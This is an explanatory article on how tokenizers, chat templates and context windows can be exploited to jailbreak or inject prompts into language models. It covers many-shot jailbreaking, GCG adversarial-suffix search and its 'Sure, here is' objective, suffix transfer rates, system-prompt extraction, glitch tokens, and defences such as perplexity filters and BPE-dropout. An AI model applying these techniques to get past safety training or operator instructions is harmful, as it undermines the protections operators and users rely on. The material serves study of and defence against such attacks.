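# Tokenizer and context-window attacks on language models

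## Tokens, special tokens and the context window

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The software around it picks a piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Tokenizer and context-window attacks are attempts to get around those refusals, or around the instructions a company has given its chatbot, by exploiting the way text reaches the model. Researchers have described such attacks since 2019.

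### How a tokenizer cuts up text

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words can't cover every word. Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a back-up dictionary for the rest. To solve this, *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) proposed building rare words from smaller pieces. Its method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), adapts a compression algorithm from 1994, and most language models still use it.

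BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives an example in which the training text contains only five different words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters in these words (b, g, h, n, p, s, u).

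| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

The pair u + g wins the first round because it occurs 20 times: 10 in "hug", 5 in "pug" and 5 in "hugs". The winner of the second round occurs 16 times, against 15 for h + ug, so two more occurrences of "hug" in the text would have reversed the order of the last two merges. The tokens in a vocabulary, and the order in which they are added, depend on which pairs were common in the text used to build it.

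The tokenizer can also encode a word that the text never contained, such as "bug". It splits the word into b, u and g, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The first joins u and g, and the other two don't apply, so the result is b + ug. If the ten tokens are numbered in order, letters first, the model receives "bug" as 1, 8 and "hug" as 10. The words differ by one letter, but their sequences have no number in common, and the numbers don't record how either word is spelled.

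This toy tokenizer cannot represent a word with a letter outside the starting seven, such as "thug". OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), whose tokenizer many later models copied, avoids the problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte. Computers store all text as bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any string. Its vocabulary of 50,257 entries consists of the 256 byte values, 50,000 merges, and one marker for the end of a document.

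The canonical tokenisation of a text is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. Other sequences usually spell the same text (b + u + g also gives "bug"), but models are normally trained only on the canonical one.

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and before it. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of tokenizers in open models, the tokenizer typically learns its merges from a smaller dataset. Ideally that dataset resembles the model's training data, but often it does not. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, while the GPT-NeoX project built a new one from the same collection of text that it used for the model. Vocabulary sizes also vary, from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 256,000 for Google's Gemma.

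### From a token to an embedding

The model uses a token's number only to look up a row in a table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row, a learned list of numbers, is the token's embedding. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and each embedding has *d* numbers, the table holds *V* × *d* numbers. The textbook chapter *Tokenizers* describes a very small model of Shakespeare's text with 62 tokens and 96 numbers per token, or 5,952 in all. Sennrich and colleagues used 620 numbers per token, which comes to 37.2 million for a vocabulary of 60,000.

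The rows mean nothing before training, which gradually adjusts them towards values that help the model predict text. Tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar rows. In many models, training adjusts an input token's row this way only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its row stays close to its starting values or shrinks towards zero, and the model learns nothing about the token even though the tokenizer can still produce it.

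### One sequence for everybody

Some tokens, called special tokens, mark the structure of the input. Developers add them to the vocabulary by hand, and the tokenizer normally handles them outside the merging procedure. GPT-2 needed only one, an end-of-document marker. A chatbot needs more because its input comes from several sources. The operator, the company or developer that deploys the model, writes its standing instructions (the "system" text). The input also includes the user's messages and the model's earlier replies.

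A chat template is the fixed layout that combines the operator's instructions and the user's message with markers. A generic template starts with a marker that opens the system text, followed by the operator's instructions and an end marker. The user's turn follows, with its own opening marker, message and end marker. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. If the software leaves out this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the example in Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the operator tells the model to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

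Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such chat models that use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. So the markers have their effect only through training. The model was trained on many conversations in which rules followed the system marker and requests followed the user marker, and it learned to continue text accordingly.

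The model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and any document the user uploads or web page the chatbot fetches. The operator's instructions have no separate channel or special protection. The model has to infer who is speaking from the markers and the content, and it can misidentify the speaker if the software lets a user type text that the tokenizer converts into a real marker.

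### The context window

The context window is the maximum length of the sequence in tokens. It has to hold the system text, the conversation so far, documents, results from tools such as web search, and the answer the model is still writing.

In early 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. The standard version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was still that size when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a version with 16,000 tokens, or about 20 pages. Anthropic had already expanded the window of its Claude models from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens in May 2023. In February 2024, Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) reported that this model raised the limit from 32,000 to 1 million tokens for a limited group of testers, and that Google had reached 10 million in internal research.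 By 2026, windows of a million tokens were common. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million for the company's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and 200,000 for the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which the input can take up 922,000. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

The software around the model determines what happens when the text does not fit. According to Google's *Long context*, a common approach when windows were small was to drop the oldest messages as new ones came in. Dropped text, including instructions, has no further influence on the answer. Newer systems more often summarise the earlier conversation or reject a prompt that is too long. A large window also does not guarantee even attention to everything inside it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall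 decline as the number of tokens grows.

### Learning from the prompt

The text in the window can also change what a model is able or inclined to do, which developers call in-context learning. Unlike training, which permanently changes the model's weights (its internal numbers), in-context learning lasts only while the examples stay in the window. The best-known demonstration uses Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini 1.5 could not translate into it unaided, but when Google's researchers put a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt, the model translated from English about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

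More examples generally work better, and fairly predictably so. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on ordinary question-answering tasks with no connection to safety. They measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the intended answer, a figure that is zero when the model is certain of it and grows as the answer becomes less likely. With *n* examples (or "shots") in the prompt, the average follows a power law of the form

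*C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

where *C* sets the starting level, *α* the speed of learning and *K* a floor. If *α* were 0.5 and *K* zero, four times as many examples would halve the figure. The formula does not distinguish between good habits and bad ones. A long run of examples in which an assistant behaves badly is, as far as the mechanism goes, one more thing to imitate.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

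After the main training run, a model will continue more or less any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it on conversations so that it follows instructions. They also give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, for instance by giving it refusals to copy or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The details vary. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Opus 5 to follow values that the company had set out in a written constitution.

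A model can be trained to follow instructions without being trained to refuse harmful ones. Researchers keep such "helpful-only" models, and Anil and colleagues used one to write the harmful sample dialogues for their experiments. According to Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) in *Adversarial Tokenization*, safety training shifts probability from harmful answers to harmless ones for requests in their canonical tokenisation. This suggests a general method of attack, which is to put a request in a form that the model can still understand but that safety training hardly covered. It is less certain how far this explains each particular attack.

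A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source enters the sequence and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page that contains a line telling chatbots to recommend a certain brand of tea. If the summary recommends that tea, the injection has worked, even though recommending tea breaks no safety rule and the user is the victim, not the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. By June 2023, OpenAI had warned developers that instructions in untrusted data from a tool could make a model take unintended actions, and had advised them to have users confirm any step with real consequences, such as sending an email. The two kinds of attack overlap when a user types something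 that passes for the operator's text.

### What a success rate measures

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack produces the forbidden behaviour. To decide which attempts succeeded, Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals. Such a classifier is easy to run, but an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. Geh and colleagues note that automated judges often miss this, so they chose StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far a response actually answers the harmful request. The choice of judge matters more here than for most attacks because cutting up or disguising a request also makes it harder for the model to understand, so the model may well comply in tone while producing nonsense.

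The number of attempts matters just as much. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.02, that is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and an average of 2% could also mean that the attack always works on one request in fifty and never on the rest, in which case repeating a request doesn't help. In one experiment, Geh and colleagues generated 512 answers to a single request at each setting and reported the mean score, but an attacker would need only the best answer. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

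### The dependence test

Changing the tokenizer or the context window can help show whether an attack depends on it. An attack that consists of one strange vocabulary entry should fail on a model whose tokenizer splits the same text into other pieces. A request written backwards is harder to classify. It breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, but if it works equally often on models with quite different vocabularies, those tokens are probably not the reason. The most extreme comparison would be with a model that reads raw bytes and has no learned merges. Land and Bartolo mention such designs, which developers have mostly avoided because they run more slowly.

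A larger context window prevents some attacks and makes others possible. A prompt just long enough to push the operator's instructions out of a 4,000-token window leaves them in place in a million-token window. An attack that needs hundreds of long examples requires a large window, so it could not have existed in early 2023.

The test rarely isolates the tokenizer's effect. Researchers can't simply swap a trained model's tokenizer, because each row of the embedding table corresponds to a particular entry in the old vocabulary. They mostly compare different models instead, but those also differ in their training data and safety training. A failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence that an attack depends on the tokenizer than a successful transfer is that it doesn't.

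## Trigger strings found by automated search, 2019–2023

Automated search for attack strings began on models much simpler than chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for "universal triggers", short strings that would change a model's output whatever text came with them. Their program started with filler text and swapped tokens, keeping the changes that made a chosen wrong output more likely across a batch of examples. Anyone could paste in the finished trigger, although finding it required the model's weights.

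Adding three unrelated words, one of them an actor's surname, to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding a single word cut it to 46%. A senseless string of six tokens led the smallest version of GPT-2 to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same string led the next larger version to do so in 58 of 100, although the search had not used that model.

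The GPT-2 result doesn't show whether the trigger depended on the tokenizer, because both versions of the model use the same one. The classifier triggers are better explained by shortcuts that the models had learned and the search found. In one task, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions. Of all the words in the dataset, "nobody" had the strongest statistical link with the contradiction label. It also worked against a model that builds its representation of each word from characters, so the way a tokenizer splits text probably had little effect.

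### Why searching over tokens is hard

Attacks on image classifiers were already routine by 2019, partly because a program can make a pixel very slightly brighter and check whether that helps. Tokens are discrete, so a program searching for a trigger string can't make such small changes. It also can't try every string, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens.

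Once the model has looked up the embeddings, the rest of its computation is smooth, so the program can calculate a gradient, which shows how the output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly in any direction. Swapping a token replaces its embedding with another row of the embedding table, which may be far away, where the gradient may be quite different. The program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on them to find out which ones help. An attacker with the weights could fairly easily adjust the embeddings directly, but the resulting numbers usually match no token, and public chatbots accept only text.

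The search produces a sequence of tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens. Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger to text and back after each swap, and found that this mismatch rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens. It has more chances to occur in longer strings.

### Suffixes against chatbots

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of search to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Earlier attempts had mostly failed. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called the adversarial suffix, to the user's unchanged request.

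The search does not try to produce a particular harmful answer, since many different answers would serve. It tries to make the model begin by agreeing. If the request were for a pancake recipe, the target opening would be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". For a request *x*, a suffix *s* and an opening *y*, the program minimises

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

to make that opening as likely as possible. The bet is that a model that has begun to comply will carry on. The opening repeats the request for a reason: a suffix could easily get a bare "Sure" by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

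To find one suffix that worked widely, Zou and colleagues added up this quantity over 25 requests, bringing in each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The suffix succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2, both open models. They also added up the quantity over several models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, which is simple only when the models share a tokenizer. They then tried the suffixes with 388 new requests on commercial chatbots, whose weights they did not have.

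| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

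In the last row, which people usually quote, a request counts as a success if any of the suffixes worked. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt. The success rates in the single-suffix rows are still far above the baselines.

The suffixes worked on models that cut the same text into quite different tokens, so although the search depended on the tokenizer, the finished string did not entirely depend on it. Zou and colleagues suspected that similarity between models helped, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would explain why GPT-3.5 was so easy to attack. The researchers also noticed that a long search could make a suffix fit its source models better but transfer worse, so some of what the search finds is probably specific to those models.

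The GCG researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working. However, blocking individual strings does little to fix the vulnerability. *AmpleGCG* (2024) points out that GCG keeps only the suffix with the best score and passes over many others that also work.

### Which tokens the searches select

The suffixes aren't quite as random as they look. One of the first contained a garbled instruction to repeat the opening sentence with "Sure" in front, which is roughly the response the search was designed to produce. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with many other goals, mainly against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In one experiment, a 64-token string made a car dealer's chatbot offer a refund for a $100,000 Honda Civic in every trial, despite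 strict instructions never to give refunds.

Geiping and colleagues then counted the tokens in all their attack strings. Brackets and other punctuation appeared often, as did pieces of program code and a fragment of the marker that separates user from assistant in Llama 2's chat template. The researchers think these tokens make it harder for the model to distinguish the user's text from its own. Often the attack string left a bracket open and the model closed it in its reply, as if finishing the user's text, before returning to normal behavior. Code seems to work similarly, by moving the model into a setting where it executes instructions and the rules of conversation don't apply.

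The strings also contained glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model has hardly seen in training, such as "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer". The program found these tokens without being instructed to look for them. They are the part of the strings most clearly tied to one tokenizer.

Trigger strings do not need rare tokens, though. A search restricted to non-alphabetic symbols got Llama 2 to reveal its secret system text 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for strings drawn from the larger set of ordinary keyboard characters. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a simpler attack in which adding one character to the end of the chat template was enough to make open models answer harmful requests. Many of the characters that worked were very common tokens, and their effect seemed to depend on the kind of text in which they had appeared during training.

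### Perplexity filters and random re-splitting

Strings like these are easy to spot. A language model can measure how surprising a text is by its perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

A text's perplexity is higher when the model assigns its tokens lower probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set a perplexity filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set, so that only the GCG suffix would trigger it. The filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models.

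The filter also flagged 6% of harmless instructions on average, and 9% in a version that checks the text in short stretches. For Vicuna, the rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many false alarms to justify rejecting every flagged prompt, and suggested further checks instead. They also tried to evade their own filter by making low perplexity part of the search's goal. GCG was poor at optimizing for both aims. At the last setting where the attack still had some effect, only 20% of the strings got past the stricter filter. With strings of ten tokens instead of twenty, 32% did.

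Their other defence, BPE-dropout, involves the tokenizer more directly. It skips some of the tokenizer's merges at random, so that "hug" may reach the model as h + ug or h + u + g without any change to the text. The table gives success rates with normal tokens and with 40% of merges skipped.

| Model | With suffix, normal | With suffix, re-split | No suffix, normal | No suffix, re-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
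| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Falcon complied with most requests with or without the suffix, so its results are not very informative. On Vicuna, the suffix raised compliance by 73 percentage points with normal tokens and by 41 after re-splitting. On Guanaco, the gain fell from 64 points to 19. Comparing the same model under both conditions gives better evidence than comparing two different models. It suggests that a GCG suffix depends partly on its exact tokens, but that a good deal of its effect survives without them. Some of the drop may occur because re-splitting makes the model slightly worse at understanding any text.

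The defence also makes the model worse at understanding prompts. Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, fell from 54% to 48%, and the extra tokens take up room in the context window. Vicuna also became slightly more willing to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. Jain and colleagues got a much larger effect by having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5% but lowered answer quality by about 10%.

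*GhostPrompt* (2026) tested both tokenizer-level defences on a newer suffix attack against models that take both images and text, and neither worked very well. Re-splitting reduced the attack's success by less than 10%. The perplexity filter flagged almost every attack but raised far too many false alarms, and surrounding the suffix with more ordinary text let some attacks through.

### Readable strings and uneven transfer

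Attackers can evade filters that look for gibberish by using readable triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already found natural-looking triggers for classifiers, in response to Wallace and colleagues. *AutoDAN* (2023) did the same for chatbots, using a gradient search that produces long, readable prompts. When a trigger is an ordinary sentence, there is less reason to think that odd tokens explain its success. Later attackers also used language models to write the sentences, or searched over the pixels of an image.

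The claim that suffixes transfer between models has held up only in part. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate, which corrects for models that comply without one. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Although the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer, suffixes did not transfer reliably between them.

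How developers had trained the model seemed to matter more. Models that had only learned to copy refusals were easy to break, while models whose training rewarded preferred answers resisted even suffixes made for them. On Llama 2 13B, such suffixes raised the success rate by an average of 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the 7B version. One difference is that Meade and colleagues judged success with a classifier for harmful content, while the earlier work looked for refusal phrases. Chance also plays a part, because most of Meade and colleagues' runs found no good suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found a similar spread on Gemma 2 among more than a thousand suffixes, each made for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

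### GCG on models of 2025 and 2026

The original method, GCG, mostly fails against newer chatbots. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG suffixes succeeded on 98.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 12.7% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raised the success rate only to 15% for GPT-4o and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Attacks can also fail when the attacker has the model's weights. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B directly and succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. Their search was fairly short, so a longer one might do better. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. On a very small Qwen model, it was 93.3% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged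 the answers. Results also vary widely between open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports 5% success for a direct attack on Llama 3 8B and 77% for one on Mistral.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GCG for prompt injection. They hid the strings in emails and other data that an AI agent reads, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Strings that had worked on a small Qwen model succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This would be expected if the strings depended on Qwen's tokenizer, but models in one family also share much of their training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

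The same study raises doubts about the gradient's usefulness. On the small Qwen model, random swaps did about as well as gradient-chosen ones (33% against 25%). Readable injections written by another language model did better than GCG (45% against 24%), and producing a general-use injection this way took 2.4 hours of computing instead of 22. In *Claudini* (2026), however, AI agents devised new GCG-type algorithms that succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, while the best existing method stayed below 50%.

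## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model never learned

The glitch tokens that turn up in searches for attack suffixes can also make a model misbehave on their own. Rumbelow and Watkins came across the best-known ones in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023).

The two were sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters with similar embeddings. Most clusters made some sense, but the same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of unrelated ones. They included " TheNitrome", "embedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front). In GPT-J these tokens lay very close to the centre of the whole embedding table. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from it, compared with 1.003 for an average token. The smallest GPT-2 showed the same pattern. In the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens were among the farthest from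 the centre, perhaps because its embeddings had started from different values.

Rumbelow and Watkins then showed each model three examples of a string followed by a copy of it, and gave the model a fourth string to copy.

| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2, largest | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
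| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column matters most. The models had no trouble with random letters and digits, which the tokenizer splits into short, familiar pieces, but they failed on strings that it keeps as one unfamiliar piece.

The failures were stranger in a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat "GoldMagikarp", one answer was that they had said "slaught". About 15% of many thousands of answers contained "newcom", an ordinary token that GPT-3 could copy normally. When asked to repeat one odd token, the model sometimes wrote another that it would not write when asked for it directly. Its answers also varied at temperature zero, which normally makes a model's output repeatable. Rumbelow and Watkins judged 133 of 374 candidate tokens to be "truly weird". The models could reproduce the other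 241 in some prompts.

### From a Reddit username to an empty embedding

SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit user who posted in a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Several other counters' usernames also became tokens. Other strings came from an online shop's product pages, the log files of the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens spell all or part of the Japanese for "thirty-one", apparently because Puzzle & Dragons once ran a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

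To become a glitch token, a string has to be common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. Byte-pair encoding merges adjacent symbols that often occur together, so a username that appears beside thousands of posts eventually becomes a single token. If the developers then train the model on text with few or none of those posts, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model gets little or no training on it.

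When the token is missing from the text, the gradient for its input embedding *e* is zero. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks this row of the table slightly at every step:

*e* ← (1 − *ηλ*) · *e*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of the decay. If *ηλ* were 0.00003, 100,000 steps would leave about 5% of the row's original length. Without decay, the row stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Either way, the later layers receive almost no information about which token they are reading, and nearly the same information for every such token. This probably explains why GPT-3 responded to one such token with another.

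The model's output behaves differently. A second table turns the last layer's result, *h*, into a score for each token in the vocabulary. At every step, training lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. In the simplest form of training, the row *w* of such a token changes by

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *p* · *h*

where *p* is the probability that the model had given it. Tokens that never come next therefore all drift in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to give them almost no chance. So the model can neither read the string as one token nor write it as one. Some models, including GPT-2, use a single table for both jobs, in which case the input row drifts as well.

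Glitch tokens can also arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. BPE keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary after merging it into something longer. "GoldMagikarp" is a piece of " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the tokenizer produces it alone only when the rest of the name is missing. Land and Bartolo found such leftover tokens in many models.

### Finding glitch tokens from the weights

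Short input rows and output rows that point the same way are both visible in a model's weights, and Land and Bartolo built a detector on them. For most models with separate tables, it ranks tokens by the length of the input row, shortest first. For models with a single table, it averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, into a reference row *r*. It then computes the cosine distance of every other row from this reference:

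distance = 1 − (*w* · *r*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*r*‖)

A distance of zero means that the two rows point in exactly the same direction.

These numbers only identify candidates, so the detector next tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. It prompts the model with repetitive text that would normally make it very likely to repeat the token, and confirms the token if the model's probability of writing it stays below 1% in every prompt. Land and Bartolo checked this procedure on OLMo, a model with public training data. The rankings closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. Testing the top 2% confirmed 175 of the 191 tokens that were confirmed by testing the whole vocabulary.

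| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which use the same tokenizer. The tokenizer matches GPT-NeoX's training text, and the detector confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in that model. OLMo's developers borrowed the tokenizer but trained on other text, and the detector confirmed 178. Similarly, GPT-J, which borrows GPT-2's tokenizer, has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of them in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on the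 model's training data as well as its tokenizer.

If that is right, a new tokenizer should get rid of old glitch tokens, and it does. Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the weights of closed models, so they asked the models to repeat likely strings. Claude 2.1 failed on some strings, but Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer, failed on none. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings from the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o has a new and larger vocabulary with problem tokens of its own, several apparently from Chinese advertisements. The failures can also show which model another was derived from. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that typically cause failures in Llama 2, which fits with other evidence that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2.

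A small amount of text can create a glitch token. StarCoder2's developers published the data used to train their tokenizer, which let Land and Bartolo trace several long tokens to a single document showing how long Java variable names can be. A list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German word.

### Types and symptoms

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked for glitch tokens by testing models' behaviour instead of examining their weights. They asked seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. The three tokenizers involved contain 182,517 tokens in total, and 7,895 met this definition. The researchers sorted these by hand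 into five types.

| Type | Example | Share in GPT-4 | Share in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Symbols only | a run of brackets and quotation marks | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Contains a character outside basic English text | réalis | 8.4% | 45.6% |

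Glitch tokens differ between models largely because their vocabularies differ. GPT-4's vocabulary contains many fragments of program code, and Llama 2's contains many pieces of European words. The model itself also matters, since the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 use the same tokenizer but have only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

Li and colleagues also distinguish five symptoms: misspelling the string, declining the task, answering with something unrelated, repeating the question, and producing random characters. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters 72% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, that figure was 30%, and misspellings and repeated questions were almost as common. In one example, an older OpenAI model correctly described the game studio Nitrome when there was a space before the name, but wrote about curry when the space was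 missing and "TheNitrome" became a single token.

Glitch tokens also lie close together in the embedding space, as would be expected if training had hardly moved them. Li and colleagues used this to speed up detection with a program called GlitchHunter, which groups neighbouring tokens, tests a sample from each group and searches further only in the suspicious groups. It took about 80% less time than testing every token, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

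However, the models had learned many of these 7,895 tokens. The examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't". More than 2% of the tokens in three large collections of chat and instruction data met the definition, which would be very odd if those strings were nearly absent from training text. GPT-4's refusal to repeat an insult also counted, although its safety training caused the refusal.

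### Characters cut in half

Land and Bartolo's detector leaves out tokens that hold only part of a character, because a prompt can't display them alone. Computers store most characters outside basic English text as two to four bytes, and a tokenizer that starts from bytes can end up with a token that holds only some of a character's bytes. The euro sign, for example, consists of the bytes E2, 82 and AC. A token might contain only the first two, which don't identify a character until a third byte is added. Adding A9 instead of AC would produce the Korean won sign.

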